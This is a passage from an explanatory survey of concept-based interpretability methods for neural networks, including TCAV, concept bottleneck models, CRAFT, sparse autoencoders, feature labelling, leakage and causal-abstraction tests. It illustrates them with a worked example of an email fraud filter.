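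Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

The method needs few examples. Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work, where a network generated a picture of a dumbbell with an arm holding it. They also tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For mild disease, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and it often graded mild cases too high. The doctor they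 consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance. TCAV can't do that because it only measures how sensitive a model is to a concept.

Concept vectors can also translate a weight vector directly. Bolei Zhou and colleagues proposed this in 2018, and Yeh and colleagues describe it in their 2022 review. If a filter's last layer has two units with weights of (1.2, 2.6), and the directions for time pressure and problem alert are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), then

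$$(1.2,\ 2.6) = 2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 1 \times (0,\ 1)$$

and one can say that time pressure counts twice as much as a problem alert. With real networks the match is only approximate. Zhou and colleagues also allow no negative multipliers, which they consider harder to interpret, so a concept that counts against fraud, such as an operational tone, could not appear in the list.

To find out whether the tested concepts leave out something important, Yeh and colleagues measure the completeness of the set:

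$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concept scores alone} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

If the filter classifies 92% of emails correctly, guessing gets 50%, and the best classifier that sees only the concept scores gets 80%, completeness is (80 − 50)/(92 − 50), or about 0.71. Leaving out one concept can reduce completeness to 0. Suppose a filter flags an email whenever an odd number of ten concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the others. All ten together have a completeness of 1, but any nine have a completeness of 0, because the missing concept is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

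People still use this approach in 2025 and 2026, now mostly on language models. They still choose the concept, but they have automated the collection of examples. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) gave a language model the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and had it write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. The direction for the trait is the average activation of the resulting responses that show it minus the average of those that don't.

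### Building the concepts into the model

A concept may be hard to read from a network's activations if the network was never trained to detect it. Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of finished networks, as in TCAV, and compared them with models trained to detect the same concepts. For birds, the linear classifiers got about 9% of the concepts wrong, and the trained models about 3%. For knee x-rays, the correlation with the true values was 0.72 for the linear method and 0.84 for the trained models. Designers who know which concepts they want do better to train the model on them.

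A concept bottleneck model does this with two functions:

$$y = f(g(x))$$

A concept bottleneck model combines two functions. The first, *g*, turns an input such as an email into a list of concepts, and the second, *f*, turns that list into an answer. The designer chooses the concepts, and someone has to label each training example with the concepts it contains. Koh and colleagues convert an existing network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

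There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts, while *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concepts that people have marked. In sequential training, *g* comes first and *f* then learns from its predictions, so that *f* can adapt to mistakes that *g* tends to make. In joint training, both learn together by minimising a single sum:

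$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

*L_Y* measures the error in the answer for example *i*, and *L_C* the error in each concept *j*. The number λ sets how much the concepts count. With a λ near 0, the result is an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues compared all three with an ordinary network:

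| Training | Knee x-rays: typical error in a grade from 0 to 3 | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy for the knees, where doctors define the grade by these same concepts, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the training data. Using concepts did reduce accuracy for the birds. Joint training recovered most of the loss because it lets the concept units drift from their labels when this improves the answer, but the units may then carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

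Concepts can also make a model less dependent on misleading patterns. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appears against many backgrounds in training, and a detector for wing colour is less likely to rely on any one of them.

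### Correcting a concept

The answer depends only on the concepts, so a user can change one and get a new answer without retraining the model. If the filter has wrongly detected time pressure in the phrase "no hurry at all" in the example email, she can set that concept to absent. The score then falls from 0.5 to −1.0 and the probability of fraud from 0.62 to 0.27, so the filter no longer flags the email. The correction applies only to this email, so the filter will make the same mistake with the next one that contains the phrase. Some newer models store corrections and reapply them to similar inputs, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models.

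Corrections are harder to make when the concepts are not simply 0 or 1. In the sequential and joint bird models, each concept is an unbounded score, so a user who wants to mark the wing as red has to choose a number. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Corrections worked better with independent training, where *f* learns from true concepts and receives the same kind of input from the user. The drawback, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), is that without corrections *f* has to work with predicted concepts, which contain errors that were not in its training data.

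Koh and colleagues estimated the benefit by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the concepts with true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, because the units no longer represented the concepts they were named after. These simulations show the effect of correct values, but no radiologist took part, so we don't know whether people would supply them.

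### Concepts from language models

Labeling the examples takes the most work. Bogani and colleagues trained detectors for six email concepts on 6,384 yes-or-no labels, six for each of 1,064 emails. They used another 28,470 labels for six features of two sparrow species. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists the need for labels among the main limitations of concept bottleneck models, since many tasks have none.

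Many newer models therefore rely on other models instead of human labellers. Knab and colleagues separate two jobs that labellers used to do together: deciding which concepts the model should use and what they mean, and connecting each concept with patterns in the data. A language model can do the first job. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, then filtered out suggestions that were too long, too similar to each other or too close to the name of the class.

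For images, a vision-language model usually scores how well a concept applies. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned pictures to turn both images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. A program can compare the list for a photograph with the list for "red wing" and use their similarity as the concept's value. For text, one can ask a language model directly, for example, whether an email presses the reader to act quickly.

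This takes little human work, but nobody has checked the concepts, and the designer now depends on the quality of CLIP instead of on human labels. Knab and colleagues mention this objection. It is serious for the email filter because people disagree about what counts as time pressure, and the language model's interpretation may differ from the user's.

Research on these models has grown quickly, from 2 papers in the survey for 2020 to 50 for 2025. More than 80% of the models work only with images, most use graded concept values and a linear final step, and recent ones rely increasingly on language models and CLIP. Some models add a side channel that lets information reach the answer without passing through the named concepts. This raises accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, but a user who sets "time pressure" to absent can't be sure that the hurry in the email has stopped affecting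 the verdict.

A model can also avoid its concepts without any side channel. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem and report that it affects recent models. The mathematics is simple. Suppose CLIP describes a picture with a list *z* of 512 numbers. If each concept value is a weighted sum of these numbers and the answer is a weighted sum of the concept values, then

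$$s = w \cdot (Mz) = (M^{\top} w) \cdot z$$

where each row of *M* holds the weights for one concept. The answer is therefore just a weighted sum of the original 512 numbers. With 512 or more concepts that point in sufficiently different directions, a suitable *w* can produce any weighted sum at all, even if the concepts are words picked at random from a dictionary. High accuracy then says nothing about whether the concepts are relevant. Tapli and colleagues solve this by inserting a non-linear step between the concept values and the classifier, and they use a further technique to narrow the remaining gap in accuracy to opaque models.

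### Finding visual concepts without choosing them

When nobody knows which concepts to test or build in, an algorithm can look for them. ACE, a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, starts with about 50 pictures of one class, such as police vans. It divides each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that small segments capture textures and large ones capture objects or their parts. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network and records the network's activations. It then groups segments with similar activations into clusters and drops those that fit their cluster poorly. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and TCAV scores its importance using the segments as examples.

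For police vans, this produced clusters of tyres and police logos. For basketball, the most important cluster contained players' jerseys and not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. A TCAV user would have learned this only if she had thought to test for jerseys.

ACE gives readers clusters of pictures, and they have to name the concept themselves. When 30 people described clusters with one word each, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. In one example, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They were all describing the same cluster, but a reader given the label "face" will expect something different from one given "person".

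CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, changes several of these steps. ACE fills the area around each segment with a neutral colour, which can itself affect the activations, so CRAFT uses rectangular crops. It also takes all pictures that the model assigns to a class, including the wrong ones, since the aim is to explain the model and not the class. The main change is that a crop can contain several concepts. CRAFT looks for a small number of concept vectors such that adding them up in different amounts comes as close as possible to the activations of every crop. If two of the vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), then a crop with activations of (3, 2, 2) contains two units of one and one unit of the other:

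$$(3,\ 2,\ 2) = 2 \times (1,\ 1,\ 0) + 1 \times (1,\ 0,\ 2)$$

CRAFT requires every number to be zero or positive, so a concept can add to a crop's activations but never cancel part of another concept. This makes the results easier to read, but it limits the method to layers whose activations are never negative. If people can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the procedure on an earlier layer, where the network may still separate things that it merges later. This can split a vague concept for "parachute" into clearer ones.

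To measure importance, Fel and colleagues avoid gradients. They multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and record how much the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all concepts except } i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

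In the example email, the contributions to the filter's score are +1.5 for time pressure, +1.0 for the problem alert and −1.5 for the operational tone. For a plain sum like this, each index is the squared contribution divided by the total of the squares, which is 2.25 + 1.0 + 2.25 = 5.5. Time pressure and operational tone both get 0.41, and the problem alert gets 0.18. Unlike TCAV, the index measures the size of an effect, but it doesn't measure its direction, so it doesn't show that the operational tone counts against fraud.

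CRAFT also marks where in a picture each concept occurs. A network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". According to CRAFT, the two concepts that contributed most were one that looks like dirt and one that looks like ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow. The second matched the legs of the space suit. An ordinary saliency map would have highlighted the legs without showing which concept they matched.

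### Sparse autoencoders

Language models need a different approach, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic describe a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This probably happens because the network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction across many units. This method works as long as only a few features are present at a time.

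A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations *x* of one layer for each word or part of a word. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative, and then rebuilds *x* from them:

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

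Each *d* is a direction of length 1, and *b* is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the *f* values, to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing *x*, and the second adds a penalty for every active feature. A higher λ leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

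Suppose, for example, that *x* = (1.2, 1.6), *b* is zero, and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild *x* exactly from the first two directions, with *f* values of 1.2 and 1.6 and a penalty of 2.8λ. It could also use (0.6, 0.8) alone, with an *f* value of 2 and a penalty of only 2λ. Training therefore favours a direction that accounts for a frequent pattern by itself. With λ = 0.1, the best value for that direction is 1.95 rather than 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error it introduces. To avoid this shrinkage, some later versions remove the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest *f* values.

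Researchers choose the layer, the text, the number of features and λ, but they don't choose the concepts in advance. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 units into 4,096 features, many of which responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or legal language. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When they held it at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature affected what the model wrote. But about 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a large sample of text, and the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

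### Labels written by another model

No person could read examples for millions of features, so another language model writes the labels. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), where they applied it to single units. They gave GPT-4 passages in which a unit was strongly active, with its activation beside each word, and asked for a short description. They then gave the model only the description and some other passages, and asked it to predict the activation at every word. They scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

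Suppose the description is "deadlines", and the test passage is "reply by Friday or else":

| | reply | by | Friday | or | else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the rows is 0.95, so the description fits this passage well. It would fit just as well if the unit responded only to days of the week, because both descriptions lead to the same prediction here. A high score therefore can't show which description is right unless the test includes a passage where their predictions differ, such as one with a deadline but no weekday ("reply within the hour").

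Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 units of this kind in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Just over 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. Bricken and colleagues used a similar test and found that autoencoder features scored better than single units. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues used a test that needs less compute, in which a model only has to pick out which of several passages activate the feature.

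Vision-language models make concepts easier to name. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Sukrut Rao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations, named each direction after the word whose list of numbers was most similar, and used the named directions as the concepts of a bottleneck model. The autoencoder therefore determines the concepts, though their names are limited to words in the vocabulary.

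By 2025, opinions on sparse autoencoders had diverged. In March, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that linear classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and said they would give autoencoders less priority. The same month, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used a related method to trace how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before it produced "Austin". The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two results are compatible because labelled classifiers have an advantage when researchers know what to look for, and the Anthropic researchers were looking for steps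 that nobody had listed beforehand.

Labelling of this kind assumes that what the algorithm finds has a name. In July 2026, a related study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined verbalizable representations, the parts of a model's internal state that words can express.

### Cost, accuracy and number of concepts

| Method | Who chooses the concepts | Human labelling | Effect on the model's own accuracy | Number of concepts |
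|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The user | About 10 to 30 examples per concept | None | One per test |
| Bottleneck model with human labels | The designer | Thousands of labels | Slight gain for knees, loss of 2 to 7 percentage points for birds | 6 for emails, 10 for knees, 112 for birds |
| Bottleneck model with concepts from a language model | The language model, after filtering by the designer | Little or none | Usually some loss | Often hundreds |
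| ACE and CRAFT | The algorithm; people name the results | None, apart from naming | None | As many per class as the user requests |
| Sparse autoencoder | The algorithm; another model names the results | Little or none | None, as long as the model keeps its original activations | Thousands to tens of millions |

The methods that leave the model unchanged preserve its accuracy but give the user less control than a bottleneck model, in which a correction changes exactly one entry in a list. Koh and colleagues point out that even when a direction predicts "narrow joint space" well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only this concept changes. Forcing the bridge feature in Claude to a high value had an effect, but it also changed how the model wrote about other subjects.

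People won't label emails for a thousand concepts, so relying on human labels keeps the list of concepts short. Bogani and colleagues used only six, partly to avoid overburdening their participants. A language model or an autoencoder removes this limit, but someone then has to shorten the list for the reader. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active on an average word. That is still more than anyone can consider together, so even an explanation of a single word depends on who selects the few features to show.

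## When a concept label misdescribes the model

The explanation "The filter flagged this email because it hurries the reader" is just as easy to understand if hurrying the reader had nothing to do with the verdict. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produces the model's output, and readers can't judge this from its wording.

### One network explained with two sets of pictures

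Researchers who want to explain a trained model using concepts they have chosen need a probe dataset, a collection of labelled examples that they run through the model to find out which concepts it represents. They mostly use whichever collection has the labels they need. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much this choice matters by explaining the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, first with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and then with pictures from Pascal.

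One method fits a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the network's answers. For hockey arenas, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labelled images came from the ADE20k collection, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. Another method names single units after the objects they respond to. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two collections. Unit 239 was a "pool table" unit in one and a "horse" unit in the other. Both names might have been right, since a unit can respond to several things, but the name from one collection usually scored too low in the other to count as a match.

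They also computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts. On its own collection, each vector correctly ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This difference in direction can change a TCAV score. In the earlier example with two units, the direction for time pressure was (0.6, 0.8), and the fifth email's fraud score changed at a rate of −1.8 in that direction. In a perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), the rate for the same email is −0.80 + 0.90 = +0.1.

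The likely cause is that the collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and the explanation of cornfields based on Pascal includes "dog". Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. Similarly, someone who collects examples of time pressure from shop newsletters may find a direction that represents advertising instead.

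They also found that many concepts were harder for a network to recognise than the scenes they were supposed to explain. They trained a simple classifier for each concept on a network's activations and measured its normalised average precision. This score is high if the classifier ranks pictures that contain the concept above those that don't, and it can be compared between rare and common concepts. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird pictures that Koh and colleagues used, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom.

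Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should use only concepts that are easy to learn, since a network can hardly recognise bathrooms by first recognising something that is harder to recognise. This is a little too strict, because a network can combine weak cues. A majority vote among five independent cues that are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time. But a network that can barely detect a screen door probably doesn't rely on one much, and it may be using features nobody labelled, such as tiles or the general layout of the room.

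### Scores that carry more than their names

In a concept bottleneck model, the table of concepts and weights is part of the computation, so it shows the arithmetic exactly, but the concept names can still be wrong. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's numerical score carries information beyond what the concept's name describes.

Suppose a model has to tell apart two species of bird. Both are striped, and they differ only in the length of their tails. The model's only concept is "striped". Its detector gives long-tailed birds a score of 0.9 and short-tailed birds a score of 0.7, and the final step computes

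$$s = 40 \times (\text{striped} - 0.8)$$

A score of 0.9 gives *s* = 4 and a 98% probability of the long-tailed species, while 0.7 gives *s* = −4 and a probability of 2%. The model identifies nearly every bird correctly, and its concept prediction is always correct too, since both scores are above 0.5. But the explanation "it is the long-tailed species because it is striped" is false, because the score depends on the tail. If a user sees that a short-tailed bird is certainly striped and raises its score from 0.7 to 1, *s* becomes 8 and the model predicts the wrong species.

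Training the detector and the final step jointly rewards this trick. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 1 add an average of 0.23 to the concept error, but they reduce the species error from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.02. Margeloiu and colleagues multiplied the concept error by a λ of 0.01 when they trained bird models for *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, so the trick would add almost nothing to the total error at that setting.

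Their clearest evidence comes from knee x-rays. They compared models trained with a single concept each to models given the true value of the same concept. Depending on the concept, the typical error in the grade was 0.59 to 0.80 with the true value, but only 0.44 to 0.50 with a jointly trained score. The true value of a concept should be at least as useful as a guess at it, so the score must have contained other information about the knee. One jointly trained score was almost as good as ten, which together gave an error of 0.42.

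Margeloiu and colleagues hoped that separate training would prevent this, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage with separate training too. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only pictures of other digits. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell from its two concept scores whether a digit was odd or even. Both true labels were "no" for every picture, so they were no help and accuracy should have been 50%, but the second network reached 69%. Each score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary of the concept, and a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does. The second network can use such differences even though nobody trained the first to provide them.

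Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts leaves out something important. In another of their experiments, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Someone who knows the true values of those two concepts can rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained model did so 99.9% of the time, and each of its two concept scores partly revealed the sign of the third number.

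Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the leakage in the striped-bird example, because both species would get a 1 and the model would have to guess. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to near 50% on tasks with deliberately uninformative concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats models with yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the digits in their experiment than they expected. Ten yes-or-no concepts can sort images into as many as 1,024 groups, some of which will contain mostly odd digits.

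In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez attributed leakage to two shortcomings of these models. The named concepts may not be enough to determine the answer, and most models predict each concept separately, although concepts often occur together. Their model uses yes-or-no concepts, takes the earlier ones into account when it predicts the next, and puts any information the concepts lack into a separate side channel, so the reader at least knows that the answer doesn't depend on the concepts alone. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) instead penalizes each concept's score during training for containing information beyond that concept.

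A detector can also score a concept correctly by using the wrong parts of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the bird concepts and found that "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird and "leg colour" on parts other than the leg. Every bird of a species has the same labels in this dataset, so a detector can label the wing correctly by recognising the species. Margeloiu and colleagues admit that saliency maps are doubtful evidence, but this explanation is plausible and fits the results in Furby's *Interpreting concept models for effective human-machine collaboration* (2025). In his experiments, models could base their concepts on the relevant parts of the input if the training and the data were suitable, but correlations between concepts in the training data made the detectors sensitive to unrelated parts.

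### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice and a model that can use nothing else will be inaccurate. In a test that kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a model restricted to those concepts identified 48% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73% and detected the named concepts about as well.

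Such a model is useful only if it still responds properly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a training penalty for wrong answers given when all the concepts are set to their true values. With this penalty, correcting concepts made the leaky model more accurate. The model also used the concepts much as the restricted model did. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average. Two restricted models trained from different random starting values shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the restricted one.

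His evidence is good on accuracy and corrections but weaker on explanation. He says that when the concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. The 22 concepts determine the restricted model's answer, including its mistakes, even though they don't determine the species. In the leaky model, the additional 25 percentage points of accuracy come from activations that the explanation leaves out. The leaky model is better for a birdwatcher who wants the right species, but the restricted one may be better for an auditor who wants to know why it made a particular mistake.

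Correcting a concept can also increase a model's error. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed that leakage is harmless if the unnamed part contains whatever the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in its own score. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that these two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help. In its counterexamples, the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as nearly as one likes, but replacing a predicted concept with its true value increases the average error by an arbitrarily large amount.

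Verghese and colleagues are most concerned about users who correct only some of the concepts, as most users will. With the email filter, this can do harm even without leakage. Suppose the filter detects time pressure and an operational tone in a genuine email that has neither. The two mistakes cancel, the score is −0.5, and the filter rightly lets the email through. If a user removes only the operational tone, the score rises to 1.0 and the filter flags the email. The researchers found that training for the case where all concepts are correct doesn't reliably prevent such harm. They reduced it substantially by also penalising any increase in error as the number of corrections rises from none to all.

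### Features that change from run to run

When an algorithm discovers the features and somebody names them afterwards, a name can fit the examples it was based on and still be wrong. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an older language model from Google. The sentences that activated a unit most strongly often shared a simple pattern, but in a different collection of text, the same unit seemed to follow a different pattern. A complicated response can look simple because any one collection contains only a narrow selection of possible sentences. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for units of GPT-2 XL and reported that even the most confident labels had high error rates on new sentences.

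Sparse autoencoders were meant to find directions with a single meaning. If these directions were the model's own basic concepts, a second search should find them again. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% appeared in both. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total activation of the features, was more consistent than the type that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

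The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. Bricken and colleagues had noticed that a feature in a small autoencoder can split into several in a larger one. A feature for text in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, became three, one of which responded mainly to the digits. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that this splitting doesn't eventually produce features that can't be divided further. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had found, and it broke many of them into parts. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also found that smaller autoencoders missed information that larger ones contained.

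Splitting can make a label false without any visible sign. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S but stayed inactive for "short", because a separate feature for that word responded instead. Someone who reads "begins with S: absent" would be wrong about both the word and the information the model has about it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features help detect concepts in a language model's activations. They trained classifiers under difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test text of a different kind from the training text. If the features corresponded to the model's concepts, classifiers built on them should have performed better than ordinary methods. They did on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods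 did not consistently improve results.

In defense of autoencoders, Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that careful design can make the features much more consistent between runs. Kenny Peng and colleagues pointed out that Kantamneni's tests concern concepts researchers already know, whereas autoencoders are most useful for finding unexpected ones. Leask and colleagues themselves say that autoencoders may still be useful, and suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

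Two different lists can also both describe the activations accurately, like the two ways of rebuilding (1.2, 1.6) in the earlier example. But rebuilding the activations accurately isn't enough to show that the model uses the features on a list. To test that, someone has to change a feature and see how the model's behavior changes.

### Intervening on the network and on its description

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a test of this kind in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It needs a network *N*, a simpler description *H*, such as the table of four concepts, and a translation τ that turns the network's activations into the concepts of the description. If *i* is an intervention on the network, the description fits when

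$$\tau\big(\text{result of } i \text{ in } N\big) = \text{result of } \tau(i) \text{ in } H$$

Changing the network and then translating the result into the description's terms must give the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the description.

Researchers usually make the change by copying activations from one input to another. Suppose email A sets a deadline. Email B has a problem alert and an operational tone but no deadline, so its score in the table is −0.5 + 1.0 − 1.5 = −1.0 and it gets no flag. The researcher runs both emails through the network and replaces the part of B's activations labeled "time pressure" in the translation with the same part of A's. B's score in the table rises to 0.5, which earns a flag, so the network should now flag B too. If it doesn't, the label misdescribes that part of the activations, even if that part predicts perfectly which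 emails contain deadlines. The share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the description's prediction measures how well the description fits.

This test is much stricter than checking whether a label matches a feature's activations, but its result depends on which translations the researcher allows. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network fits any description if the translations are unrestricted. The reason is roughly that if no two emails produce exactly the same activations, a complicated enough translation can identify each email, compute whether it contains a deadline, and store the answer under "time pressure". To carry out a swap, it can then output whatever activations make the network give the required verdict. The description can therefore pass the test even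 if the network itself doesn't compute whether an email contains a deadline.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models, whose weights were random. These models can't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". But with a flexible enough translation, they matched a description of how to do the task in 100% of the swaps. This resembles the problem of strange variables that Franklin-Hall found in Woodward's theory.

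Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, in which each concept is a direction or a small set of directions in the activations. This restriction makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks represent concepts linearly. If the test fails, the description may be wrong, or the network may represent "time pressure" nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation should be allowed to be.

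### Measuring faithfulness

A common shortcut for testing an explanation is to delete the concept it ranks highest, for instance by painting over it in grey, and see whether the model's answer changes. In the 2026 conference paper *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja distrust such tests because it is unclear how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and because the altered picture may be so unlike the training data that the model's response means little.

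A proposed measure called SURF calculates what the explanation itself implies about the network's output. It multiplies the amount of each concept in a picture by the importance that the explanation gives it, adds the products for each possible class, and compares the totals with the network's own scores. The calculation is deliberately simple because the reader would have to do it in her head. If she needs another neural network to connect the explanation with the answer, as some earlier measures allowed, she is as puzzled as before.

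SURF compares the probabilities of all the classes, not just the most likely one. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top class is the same, but the distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2.

Kumar and Ahuja first checked the measures. They started with a perfect explanation, the network's own final weights, and replaced first its importances and then all of it with random numbers. SURF's distance rose from 0 to 0.86 when only the importances were random, and to 0.88 when everything was. An earlier measure still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it never used them. By another measure, from Yeh and colleagues, the random explanation matched the network's top answer 98% of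 the time and the perfect one only 9%.

They then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. The table shows some of the results for a network that recognises 101 kinds of object.

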